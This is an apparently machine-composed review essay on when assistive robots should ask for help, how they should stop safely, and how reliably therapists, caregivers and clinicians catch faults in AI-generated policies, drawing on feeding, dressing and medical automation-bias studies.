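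That separation matters because asking a question doesn't help when the robot is unable to make the movement. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) simulates ten possible movements, describes each result in words and adds "none of the above" as an option. If only one movement passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over and steer the arm, then learns from the correction.

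With 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps in a cup-moving task. The rate was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several control models triggered the request. These figures count a spoken question as one step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering. That probably understates the effort for someone whose speech is slow or hard to understand.

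A system can also meet its target while asking far too often. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot arm in a toy kitchen needed help, aiming to miss at most 20% of the moments when help was needed. The method caught about 82% of those moments, which met the target, but only about 32% of its requests came when the robot needed help. A small model trained on step-by-step human labels caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were justified. This model doesn't guarantee a maximum miss rate, and an expert has to label every step, but most users would find it much less annoying.

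### Why the guarantee can fail

Conformal prediction relies on *exchangeability*. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this to mean that the order of the cases does not affect their joint probabilities. In practice, the new request must look like another draw from the same source as the calibration cases.

This condition may not hold for a new user. Suppose the developer calibrates the robot on ten people and it reaches 90% on average. That average could come from 94% for nine of them and 54% for the tenth, who might have unclear speech or use unusual names for things. A robot given to someone like the tenth person will often discard what they want. Collecting cases from each user would help, and Ren and colleagues suggest doing so at home, but a person who tires easily may not want to answer 400 practice questions.

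Conditions also change for the same user. The man may move house, get a new wheelchair or recover some use of his arm. Karli and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer applied when they moved objects or introduced new ones, and fewer than half of the system's requests for help were justified in those tests. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compared two conformal methods in conditions that violated their assumptions, and the methods missed their 90% target in nearly all cases.

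The robot's own behavior can lead to situations that differ from those it was calibrated on. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that updating a control policy can invalidate the guarantee, because the new policy leads to different situations. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after their robot learns from corrections. An assistive robot that gets a new policy every time its user complains might need fresh calibration cases each time. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that pedestrians also change course in response to a robot's plan, so a cut-off based on how they walked before may no longer be valid. Similarly, a user who learns that the robot misunderstands "the blue one" may start to phrase requests differently.

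Not every change reduces coverage. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the loss depends on how much the pattern of errors changes, so a robot that starts further from an obstacle may be unaffected. The paper also describes a running statistical test that compares new cases with old ones and signals when they start to differ. A robot could use this signal to ask for help more often until someone recalibrates it.

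### Counting the user's effort

Neither method described so far measures how much a question burdens the person answering it. Banerjee and colleagues tried to predict this burden for a robot that picks up food with a fork and can ask the user how to do it.

The study began with an online survey of 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who restricted their own movement to simulate the effects of a stroke, and 89 people without limitations. For about an hour and a half, participants answered a question from a supposed robot every one or two minutes. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required participants to draw a box around a piece of food or explain why the robot had failed. In some rounds, participants also had to add numbers or transcribe a video, to simulate being busy.

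After each question, participants rated their workload on a shortened form of NASA-TLX. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, weighting mental demand at 40%, effort at 40% and time pressure at 20%. The average was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the wording of the mental demand question may explain part of it. The first group rated how "mentally or physically" demanding each task was, while the second rated only mental demand.

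A simple linear model then predicts workload from the person's starting level and the questions they have already answered. Its typical error was about 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.30 for predicting the average. Its predictions are still only a rough guide to how any one person feels.

The robot has six ways to skewer a piece of food, which differ in the fork's angle and rotation. For each, it estimates the chance of success and a margin of uncertainty. It takes a pessimistic estimate for the best option and an optimistic one for the second best, and calculates the gap:

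$$G = (\text{second best} + \text{its margin}) - (\text{best} - \text{its margin})$$

The robot asks if G is greater than the predicted workload multiplied by a weight, w. Suppose the best option has an estimated success rate of 0.7 with a margin of 0.2, and the second best has 0.6 with a margin of 0.25. G is the second option's upper estimate minus the best option's lower estimate, or 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. If the predicted workload is 0.4 and w is 0.5, the robot asks, because 0.35 is greater than 0.2. If w is 1, it goes ahead on its own, because 0.35 is less than 0.4. The rule resembles the expected-cost formula, with workload in place of c, but G measures doubt about which option is best, not the probability of error. The method assumes that the user always names the best option.

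In simulation, Banerjee and colleagues compared this rule with never asking, always asking, and asking at random but less often as the meal went on. The overall score gave 70% of the weight to success per attempt and subtracted 30% of the rise in predicted workload. They repeated the test with workload models trained on different groups:

| Method | Success, model from 89 people without limitations | Overall score | Success, model from 14 people with limitations and 3 therapists | Overall score | Success, model from everyone | Overall score |
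|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.292 | 0.354 | 0.292 | 0.354 | 0.292 | 0.343 |
| Always ask | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.727 | 0.359 | 0.727 | 0.359 |
| Ask at random, less over time | 0.399 | 0.425 | 0.303 | 0.353 | 0.303 | 0.330 |
| Compare gap with workload | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.336 | 0.342 | 0.503 | 0.376 |

The new rule had the highest overall score with two of the three models, but by margins well within the variation between runs. With the model for the people it is meant to help, it had the lowest score of the four. With that same model, either never asking or always asking scored higher than the new rule under all seven other weightings of success against workload that the researchers tried.

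The workload model did affect how often the robot asked for help. The robot asked about 87% of foods with the model from people without limitations, 67% with the combined model and 33% with the model from people with limitations and therapists. Such a large drop is surprising because the survey averages were close, at 0.36 and 0.40. But the models make very different predictions as the robot asks more questions. If workload starts at 0.5 and the robot asks about every food, the model from people without limitations predicts that workload will fall to about 0.23, while the model from people with limitations and therapists predicts that it will rise to 1, the top of the scale. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their models' predictions over time are "not always intuitive".

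The real trial gave clearer results. Nineteen people each used three versions of the robot, with two plates per version. Each plate held a piece of banana, a baby carrot and a piece of cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each piece. Users answered its questions aloud.

| Method | Foods picked up per plate (of 3) | Questions per plate | Change in workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
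| Never ask | 2.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Compare gap with workload | 2.53 | 1.74 | +0.21 |
| Always ask | 2.68 | 3 | +0.39 |

The robot that asked selectively picked up 26% more food than the one that never asked, and it raised workload by 47% less than the one that always asked. Both differences were statistically significant. Banana caused most of the trouble because it is soft and needs a tilted fork. Compared with never asking, the selective robot picked up about one extra piece of food for every three questions. Always asking gained only one more piece for every eight additional questions, so the selective robot seems to have picked the more useful questions.

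Eighteen of the 19 participants had no mobility limitation, so the 47% figure comes almost entirely from people who can feed themselves. The other participant was a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, who rated the selective robot as more successful than the one that never asked, but reported low workload under all three methods. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions were easy to answer and that this person was used to asking for help every day. One participant can't show that disabled users in general find questions easy, but always asking might have been the better choice for this person.

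### Who should set the threshold?

The expected-cost rule and the error target require different decisions:

| | Expected cost | Target error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must choose | The harm of each mistake and the cost of a question | The share of failures to allow |
| Someone must measure | How often the robot is wrong and how often the person misses it | The right action in enough past cases |
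| Spilled tea and a dropped grape | Different thresholds | The same threshold, unless each has its own target |
| Cost of questions | Limits how often the robot asks | Plays no part in the cut-off |

An error target is easier to explain than the expected-cost rule, since most people understand "wrong no more than one time in ten". But it can hide a poor trade-off between mistakes and questions. If a mistake has a cost of 100 and a question has a cost of 2, a 10% failure rate has an average cost of 10 per task, five times that of asking. The expected-cost rule makes this trade-off explicit, but it requires assigning numbers to harms such as a scald or an interrupted conversation. Designers can combine the two, for example by setting a very low error target for hot drinks and a looser one for choosing between snacks.

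Ren and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both describe their error targets as "user-specified", but chose the values themselves in their experiments. Banerjee and colleagues likewise describe the balance between success and workload as a personal preference, but set it themselves. Pathak and Krishna invented the costs they used to test the models.

There is some evidence from robot-assisted feeding that users differ in how readily they want a robot to act. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani et al., 2025) describes a feeding robot that uses head movements, chewing and speech to predict when the user will want the next bite. A setting from 1 to 5 controls how readily the robot moves forward. Two people with motor impairments tried it at home. The man, who has a spinal cord injury, used 1, and the woman, who has multiple sclerosis, used 5. Both said that the timing suited them, and a default of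 3 would have matched neither person's setting. However, the man tried only the lowest setting, so he didn't choose it over the others, and the setting controls when the robot moves, not when it asks questions.

The user is the best judge of how burdensome a question is, and that burden changes during the day. If the man is talking to a friend at dinner and an interruption becomes twice as burdensome, the threshold for asking about the tea rises from 2.9% to 5.7%. A workload model based on group averages can't account for this, and could make the robot ask for less help from someone who, like the participant with multiple sclerosis, doesn't mind being asked.

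Users are less able to judge rare dangers. A robot that has made fifty cups of tea safely could still have an error rate of nearly 6%, twice the threshold, though its user may reasonably feel by then that its questions are pointless. Mistakes may also harm other people, such as a caregiver standing nearby. The developer is better placed to measure how often the robot is wrong, and a therapist can help judge how badly a particular mistake would hurt a particular person.

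A sensible design would let the user choose how often the robot asks about ordinary matters, with a simple setting such as "rarely", "sometimes" or "often". The developer and therapist would set a minimum frequency for questions about actions that could cause injury. The man could then turn off questions about grapes during dinner, and the robot would still check before handing him anything hot.

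## What happens to the user when the robot stops?

After the robot stops, the user still needs the plate, the meal or the jacket. They may have to rely on the robot's old settings or, if it stops while dressing them, get out of a half-fitted sleeve.

### Which settings stay in force

Keeping the old settings is harmless if the request was about convenience. If the woman in the opening case had asked her robot to announce its movements less often, a halt would leave her with more announcements than she wanted. But she complained about the robot's speed, which a halt leaves unchanged. This problem is most likely when someone first uses the Pittsburgh system, because they have no earlier policy of their own to return to.

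An approved policy can also become unsafe. If a user loses strength in their stronger arm and every proposed update to the policy fails its checks, the robot will keep handing hot drinks to that side.

There are four main fallbacks:

| Fallback | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last approved policy | The request was about convenience and the user's abilities haven't changed | The robot keeps doing what the user complained about |
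| Use a cautious default | Slower or further away really is safer for this user and task | The robot is too slow or too far away to be useful |
| Apply only the parts that passed | The new parts are safe in combination with the old ones | A new setting makes an old one more dangerous |
| Withdraw the function | Someone else can help, or the task can wait | The user goes without, or tries something riskier |

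A cautious default suits the woman with the kitchen robot. Someone could set the speed to "low" in every situation without a language model, because "low" is already an allowed value. The robot would also move slowly when driving away from her, which would waste only a little time. Caution is harder to define for a feeding robot, because stopping the fork well short of the mouth avoids hurting the person but also prevents the robot from feeding them.

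Applying only the parts of a new policy that pass their checks is risky. Suppose a user asks the robot to come closer, but more slowly. If the distance rule passes and the speed rule fails, applying only the distance rule brings the robot closer at the old speed, which is worse than either the old policy or the new one. The system should therefore check the exact combination of old and new settings that the robot would use.

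Switching off the function removes the danger posed by the robot but may create another. A caregiver in the house can fetch the plate, but if the woman lives alone, she may go without it or fall trying to reach it from her wheelchair. A compromise is to switch off only the robot's autonomous movement and let her steer it, if she can.

When a new policy fails its checks, I would keep the old one if the user had asked for a change for convenience, but switch to a cautious default or manual control if she had complained of fear or pain. Either way, she needs to know which settings are active. Otherwise she may assume the robot has slowed down and find out that it hasn't when it comes towards her.

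### Stopping halfway through getting dressed

A robot pulling a sleeve over someone's arm may have no safe place to stop. If it freezes, the arm may stay trapped in the fabric. If it backs away while still holding the jacket, it may pull on a shoulder that the user can't move.

In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) modelled how a robot might respond when a garment snags. When the robot's sensors detect too much force, it can ask the user for help through a chatbot, change its path to free the garment, or abort. If the user reports pain, it slows down and, if necessary, aborts. The researchers tested these reactions in physical trials with simulated snags.

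The model is a *Markov chain*, which divides dressing into ten stages and gives the probability of moving from each stage to the next. If the robot detects a possible snag and frees the garment, it resumes dressing. A missed snag always leads to an abort, after which the robot returns to its home position.

An earlier hazard analysis of a dressing robot supplied the constraints:

- The chance of aborting must stay below 10%.
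- The robot must finish dressing the user at least 90% of the time.
- It must finish within a set time at least 95% of the time.
- The expected cost of missed snags must stay within a chosen limit.
- The chance of freeing a snag should be as high as possible.

In formal notation, the first constraint is:

$$P_{\leq 0.1}[\mathbf{F}\ \text{abort}]$$

Here **F** means "eventually". This constraint makes an abort something to avoid, whereas many safety designs assume that stopping is always the safe outcome.

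The probabilities change as the robot gains experience with a user. After k observations, the new estimate is:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{c_0}{c_0+k}\,p_0 + \frac{k}{c_0+k}\,\bar{x}$$

The starting estimate is p₀, and c₀ sets how much weight it carries. The last term, x̄, is the average of outcomes so far, with recent ones counting for more. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% estimate that the user's help will fail, and c₀ is 4. If help then fails in three of four snags, and all four count equally, the estimate rises to 47.5%. The robot puts the new estimate into formulas the researchers worked out in advance, so it can recheck the risk during dressing. For example, if the risk of a missed snag getting worse exceeds 50%, the robot moves more gently or aborts.

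In the model, better snag detection sharply reduced that risk. Rafiq and colleagues also conclude that reliable human help can make up for poor recovery by the robot, and vice versa. Their published code supports the first of these two claims much better than the second. With the settings used for their results, the chance of eventually freeing a snag is about 70% if both methods always work, 68% if only human help works and 32% if only the robot's own recovery works. The gap arises because the robot, each time it has to choose, asks for help 65% of the time, tries to free the garment itself 5% of the time and aborts the other 30%. Many people who need a robot to dress them couldn't free a snagged sleeve, so the 32% figure applies to them unless a caregiver is nearby.

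None of these figures predicts how a real robot would perform. At the same settings, each step of dressing has only a 10% chance of going ahead without a suspected or missed snag. Even with perfect recovery, the robot would abort about 66% of dressing attempts, far above the 10% limit. The researchers analysed the model mathematically and did not test it with users. The model doesn't track how far the sleeve has gone up the arm, so it can't distinguish a return to the home position that frees the user from one that drags on the jacket.

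### What the safety standard covers

The main international safety standard for home and service robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition dates from 2014, and in July 2025 ISO registered the final draft of its replacement for approval.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), deals separately with stopping the robot, restarting it, losing power, moving it in an emergency and showing its status, so a stop button addresses only part of the problem. The draft bases the required reliability of a safety function on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. Someone with quadriplegia can't lean away from a fork, so a stop that protects them should have to be more reliable than one for someone who can. Developers must also consider whether standard figures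 for how fast people move suit the robot's users, especially older people and children.

The standard excludes medical devices, although it applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. The developer of a feeding or dressing robot first has to find out whether regulators consider the robot a medical device.

### A feeding robot built for interruptions

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a robot arm that feeds people with a fork outside the laboratory. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues designed it with two men with quadriplegia, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko. Schrenk, who died before the home trial, helped them list 15 off-nominal events, including a cough, a partial bite, a network failure and food falling off the fork. He pointed out that users could deal with many of these themselves if they could retry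 a movement, steer the arm and adjust its settings.

The arm stops if it meets too much force. The limit is 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, as the fork approaches the face. It is about 50 newtons when the fork pushes into food and 4 newtons the rest of the time. The planning software also rejects movements with large joint rotations, which users might find frightening.

A separate program, called a *watchdog*, checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If so, it sends an "all clear". The arm stops if it receives no "all clear" for half a second, so a crashed program or broken connection stops the robot without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

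Users control the robot during a meal through a web app on their own phone, tablet or computer. They can pause the arm at any time and then choose what it does next, such as resuming, going back or retrying. They can also steer the fork or individual joints themselves with on-screen buttons. After an emergency stop, however, the robot cannot move until someone restarts the software.

### Who solved the problems

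In the first study, Ko and five other people with motor impairments each used the robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. They could pause, go back and retry, but the researchers did not give them the steering controls. The table shows how many problems the users solved and how often the researchers stepped in:

| User | Main way of controlling the app | Problems solved by user | Researcher interventions |
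|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Voice | 8 | 1 |
| Participant 2 | Stylus | 2 | 10 |
| Participant 3 | Stylus | 7 | 7 |
| Participant 4 | Touch | 22 | 3 |
| Participant 5 | Touch | 5 | 1 |
| Jonathan Ko | Mouth joystick | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **47** | **24** |

The users solved about two-thirds of the problems, but Participant 4 solved almost half of those. Fifteen of his 22 problems were browser pop-ups or unwanted screens, some of which his phone's voice control may have opened after mishearing the conversation. Excluding his meal, the users solved 25 problems and the researchers intervened 21 times. According to the paper's text, Participant 1 solved 16% of his problems and Participant 2 solved 88% of hers, but the table lists 8 of 9 and 2 of 12, respectively, so the two percentages appear to be swapped.

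The totals leave out 45 failed attempts to pick up food, which users could usually resolve by trying again. Fifteen of the 24 interventions were physical, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper, and nine involved software. A user who can't move their arms could not have made the physical interventions, however good the app was.

Some of the safety rules also left the robot stuck. During Participant 3's meal, the fork missed the food and stayed pressed against the plate. The force was above the limit, so the software blocked every later movement, including the one that would have lifted the fork. A researcher had to raise the arm by hand. The team then programmed the arm to lift itself by 1 centimetre after such a failure. They also tightened the rule against large swivels, but during Participant 4's meal, the software couldn't find a way to move on from the plate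 without one. A researcher had to shut down the software, relax the rule and restart.

Recovering from an emergency stop was no easier. Ko pressed the button when the arm made an unexpectedly large movement, and it worked immediately, but the researchers had to restart the software before he could go on eating. Participant 5 pressed it by accident and needed the same help. During Participant 3's meal, a researcher pressed it but the press didn't register, so a colleague had to shut down the controllers instead.

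Four of the five participants and Ko still agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe. NASA-TLX workload scores were below the reference value of 37 for everyone except Participant 3, who scored 38. Usability ratings ranged from F to A+. These results are encouraging for a robot that was interrupted so often, but a researcher was always there to restart it.

### Five days at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in his wheelchair and some in bed. This time he had the steering controls and could adjust the arm's main positions, the speed near his mouth and the distance at which it stopped.

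The robot could not always feed Ko without help. It brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself at only six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself at only five. In difficult lighting, it located his face incorrectly. Ko told the University of Washington that people don't think about lighting when they eat. Once, reflections from his forehead interfered with the camera, and a caregiver fixed this by putting a cap on his head.

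When the robot couldn't find his face reliably, Ko didn't want it to approach on its own, so he steered the fork to his mouth himself. At first this took many movements. He then worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, so he had to press only one button. If the robot had trouble picking up food, he sometimes let it move above the plate, paused it and did the rest himself. He said he would have been frustrated if it had kept repeating a failed attempt: "Oh, stop. Just give me regular control."

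An occupational therapist judged that Ko's independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a caregiver stands by to help occasionally. Nanavati and colleagues admit they underestimated how often he would need to adjust or steer the robot. The trial shows that manual control can let a user finish a meal when automation fails, at least if the user knows the robot well. Ko was a co-author who had helped design the robot, and researchers set it up and monitored its software at every meal. A new user with a failing robot and nobody to call might stop using it.

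### What a usable stop needs

The user needs to know why the robot stopped and what to do about it. In Participant 3's case, a caregiver would have known exactly what to do from the message "the fork is pressing on the plate, so please lift the arm", whereas "Movement failed" would not have helped. Nanavati and colleagues list such explanations among the improvements their system needs.

The arm must also end up in a safe position, and which position is safe depends on the task. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi et al., 2019) describes a robot that returns to where the current action began and keeps the spoon level so that food doesn't spill. If it loses power, springs stop its arms from dropping quickly. Backing away makes sense when the robot is holding a spoon, but it could hurt someone whose arm is in a snagged sleeve. A dressing robot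 might need to relax its pull, then let go of the fabric, before it moves away.

After a stop, the user needs a way to continue without a technician, and the robot shouldn't restart by itself. Participant 1 once pressed "back" by mistake, and the arm withdrew from his mouth. An automatic setting then sent it straight back to his face. The researchers fixed this before the next meal.

The controls have to work while the user is eating. Participant 1 couldn't give voice commands while he was chewing or other people were talking, so the fork stayed at his mouth until he had finished, which took about 30 seconds per bite. Ko had to suck on a straw to click with his mouth joystick, which could make him choke if he had food in his mouth. Both also had an emergency button within reach, but that is a drastic way to pause briefly. Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and can't speak, used a head tracker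 and a one-button mouse to run the robot that Park and colleagues built. He completed more than 130 feedings at home over three days.

Their robot's stop button filled the whole screen, so a user could click anywhere to stop it. In tests with eight other people with motor impairments, the robot succeeded in 99 of 100 feedings, and the only failure was caused by an accidental click on that button. Accidental stops are a minor drawback of a button that people can hit in a hurry, as long as they can restart the robot themselves. Participant 5 couldn't restart the other robot after pressing its emergency button, and she had to wait for a researcher before continuing her meal.

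## Who should review a flagged policy, and how reliably do reviewers find faults?

In the feeding trials, a researcher was always on hand to get a stuck robot moving again. A robot in someone's home may also need a person to review its policy, and who that should be depends on what is wrong with the policy.

In their Pittsburgh study, Shankar and colleagues had two domain experts trace the logic by hand, while therapists and users rated the results. The therapists noticed faults their training covers, marking the model down for calling part of the robot's hardware an "environmental factor" and for not anticipating needs that a diagnosis suggests. The paper does not describe dividing the review of a halted policy this way.

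Software can do part of the reviewer's job. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) describes a powered exoskeleton, a device worn on the body that helps move the joints. A language model writes the exoskeleton's policies and revises them between trials. Wearers report discomfort and how much help they felt. Separate software limits the torque, or turning force, so wearers never have to judge whether a torque is safe.

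For a household robot, a sensible division might look like this:

| What is wrong | Who should look first | Why others may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot feels too close, too fast or too talkative | User | Discomfort doesn't show in the rules |
| A movement could injure this person, for example by pulling on a weak shoulder | Occupational therapist | The user may not know the risk, and the engineer may not know the diagnosis |
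| A path has no valid ending, or a question depends on something the robot can't sense | Engineer | The tree may read sensibly in plain English |
| The robot gets in the way of a household routine | Caregiver | Nobody else sees the routine every day |
| The verifier rejected a sound policy | Engineer, with the user confirming the settings | A reviewer who trusts the flag will look for something to fix |

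### A tree that needs two reviewers

Suppose the system flags this tree, which sets how far from the woman her kitchen robot should stop:

```
Is the robot approaching the user?
   yes -> Is the user in her wheelchair?
             yes -> distance = high
             no  -> go back to the first question
   no  -> distance = low
```

The fault is the instruction to go back. If the woman is out of her wheelchair, the software keeps repeating the same two questions and never sets a distance.

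A therapist could easily read "go back to the first question" as a sensible precaution. She might also know, although the tree doesn't include it, that the woman is usually out of her wheelchair because a caregiver is moving her into bed with a hoist. The robot should stay well away then, so the missing value should be "high". But to repair the tree, the therapist would have to recognise the loop, edit the file without breaking its format and find out whether the robot can tell that a wheelchair is empty. If it can't, adding "high" won't help, because the robot can't answer the question that leads to that value.

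An engineer could remove the loop in a minute by copying "low" from the last line. The tree would then get a perfect score for form, but the robot would be more dangerous because it would drive right up to the hoist.

The engineer can solve this by turning the fault into a question: "How far away should the robot stop when she is out of her wheelchair?" The woman, her caregiver or the therapist could answer it without knowing any code, and the engineer could then put the answer into the tree.

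Therapists may also find it easier to correct a robot by hand than to read its rules. *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words* (2026) notes that many rehabilitation robots leave the therapist only to observe, and describes a system that lets a therapist feel a patient's movement limits remotely, through forces on a device. Unimpaired people played the patients by performing recorded movements of impaired arms, and the setting was rehabilitation rather than household help. Even so, a therapist could show a kitchen robot where to stop by pushing it there, and an engineer could turn that stopping point into a rule.

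### How often reviewers miss errors

No published study appears to have counted the faults that clinicians, caregivers or disabled users miss when they review faulty policies for an assistive robot. The Pittsburgh therapists rated only finished policies.

The closest robot study is RoboCritics, in which Kim and colleagues gave people ten minutes per task to program a robot arm with a language model's help. Participants who worked without the automated critics could replay a simulation of the arm, but their programs still had many faults. The scores don't separate faults people overlooked from faults they saw but couldn't fix. People also noticed problems the critics missed. One participant with the critics complained that an automatic fix left the arm stuck avoiding an object when it could have moved above it.

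Better measurements come from medicine, where researchers have tested how well clinicians check advice from AI. A common problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the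 group given sound recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If scores on those cases didn't fall, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The effect on someone who reads the bad advice may be even larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

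Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

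| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast-imaging decisions, also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias. This is discouraging for robot policies, because hardly any therapists or caregivers have experience reviewing them.

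Bad advice is more persuasive if it appears to have evidence behind it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI system's answer with its sources, and then keep or change their own. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which they thought a source supported the AI, but in only 2 of the other 25. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which sources looked convincing. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Overall, the system did more good than harm, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

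The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates from tissue samples. They reversed their initial judgement to match the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those cases their initial judgement had been right. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the estimates, but that isn't the rate at which the experts missed bad advice, because the total includes estimates for which the AI's advice was good. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

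More reassuringly, *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to realise that something is absent. This matters for robots, where the omission could be a speed or a user's weak arm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that found no detectable difference between clinical notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but such a comparison could easily miss a few serious errors.

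None of these percentages can be used as a miss rate for robot policies. The clinicians received plausible advice with no sign of a fault, whereas the reviewer of a halted policy knows that it failed a check. This should make the reviewer less likely to approve it without scrutiny, but they may trust the verifier's diagnosis too much. For example, a reviewer who is told that a distance is missing may fill it in without noticing that the robot approaches from the user's weaker side.

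### Do rare flags get closer attention?

If a system halts only once every few months, its reviewer might take each flag seriously. Experience with hospital prescribing software gives some support for this. The software warns of allergies, interactions and wrong doses, often so frequently that clinicians stop paying attention, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians at outpatient practices overrode about 53% of alerts, and that roughly half of the overrides they examined were appropriate. But a person who has learned to dismiss warnings may also dismiss an important one.

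Research on visual search suggests the opposite. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When half the cases in a test session contained cancer, radiologists missed 12%.

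Alert fatigue depends largely on how often warnings arrive, while the search effect depends on how often the reviewer finds something when they look. Someone who receives one flag a month, nearly always for a real fault, is least prone to both. If flags are just as rare but the verifier raises most of them because of clumsy wording, the reviewer will soon expect to find nothing.

A check of form like the one in Pittsburgh flags only structural problems, so a reviewer will get used to finding structural faults. A rule that would injure the user might appear in very few of the flagged trees, and the flag wouldn't identify it. Keeping flags rare doesn't help the reviewer notice such a rule.

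Reviewers can sometimes catch errors even when they are rare. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and 12 of those errors did harm by the study's strictest definition. The other 108 did no harm of that kind, although some readers may have been wrong without the AI's help too. These readers were pathologists doing familiar work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Watching a robot approach an empty chair is much easier than reading thirty decision trees, so reviewers should see the policy in action, at least in simulation.

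AI-drafted clinical notes show how hard it is to tell whether reviewers are paying attention. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 notes and found 94.7% free of significant errors. In a larger set of 960, they left 14.9% unedited. Most of the unedited notes probably needed no correction. Medical Economics (2026) took them as a sign that physicians are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, which may also be true.

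A robot company could measure reviewers' attention directly by planting policies with known faults among the flagged ones, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. This would give reviewers practice and show which faults they miss, but it would be safe only if the software could never put a planted policy into use. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes a related form of training, in which people watch deliberately poor robot behaviour and explain what they think the robot's policy is.

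### What the flag should contain

A bare label such as "invalid logic" isn't enough of an explanation. *REX* (2024) used written scenarios in which a robot ran into a conflict while carrying out a request and changed its plan. When the explanation gave only the type of conflict, participants called it insufficient for fully accepting what the robot did in 45.8% of responses. They wanted to know the robot's reasons and the circumstances.

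For the woman's stopping-distance tree, a useful flag might look like this:

| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| What failed | No stopping distance when the user is out of her wheelchair |
| What nobody has checked | Whether the distances suit her |
| What she said | "It comes too close, too fast" |
| Nearest version that passes | The same tree with "high" in the gap. The software suggested this value, and nobody has confirmed it |
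| What the robot is doing now | Low speed everywhere. Automatic approach is off |
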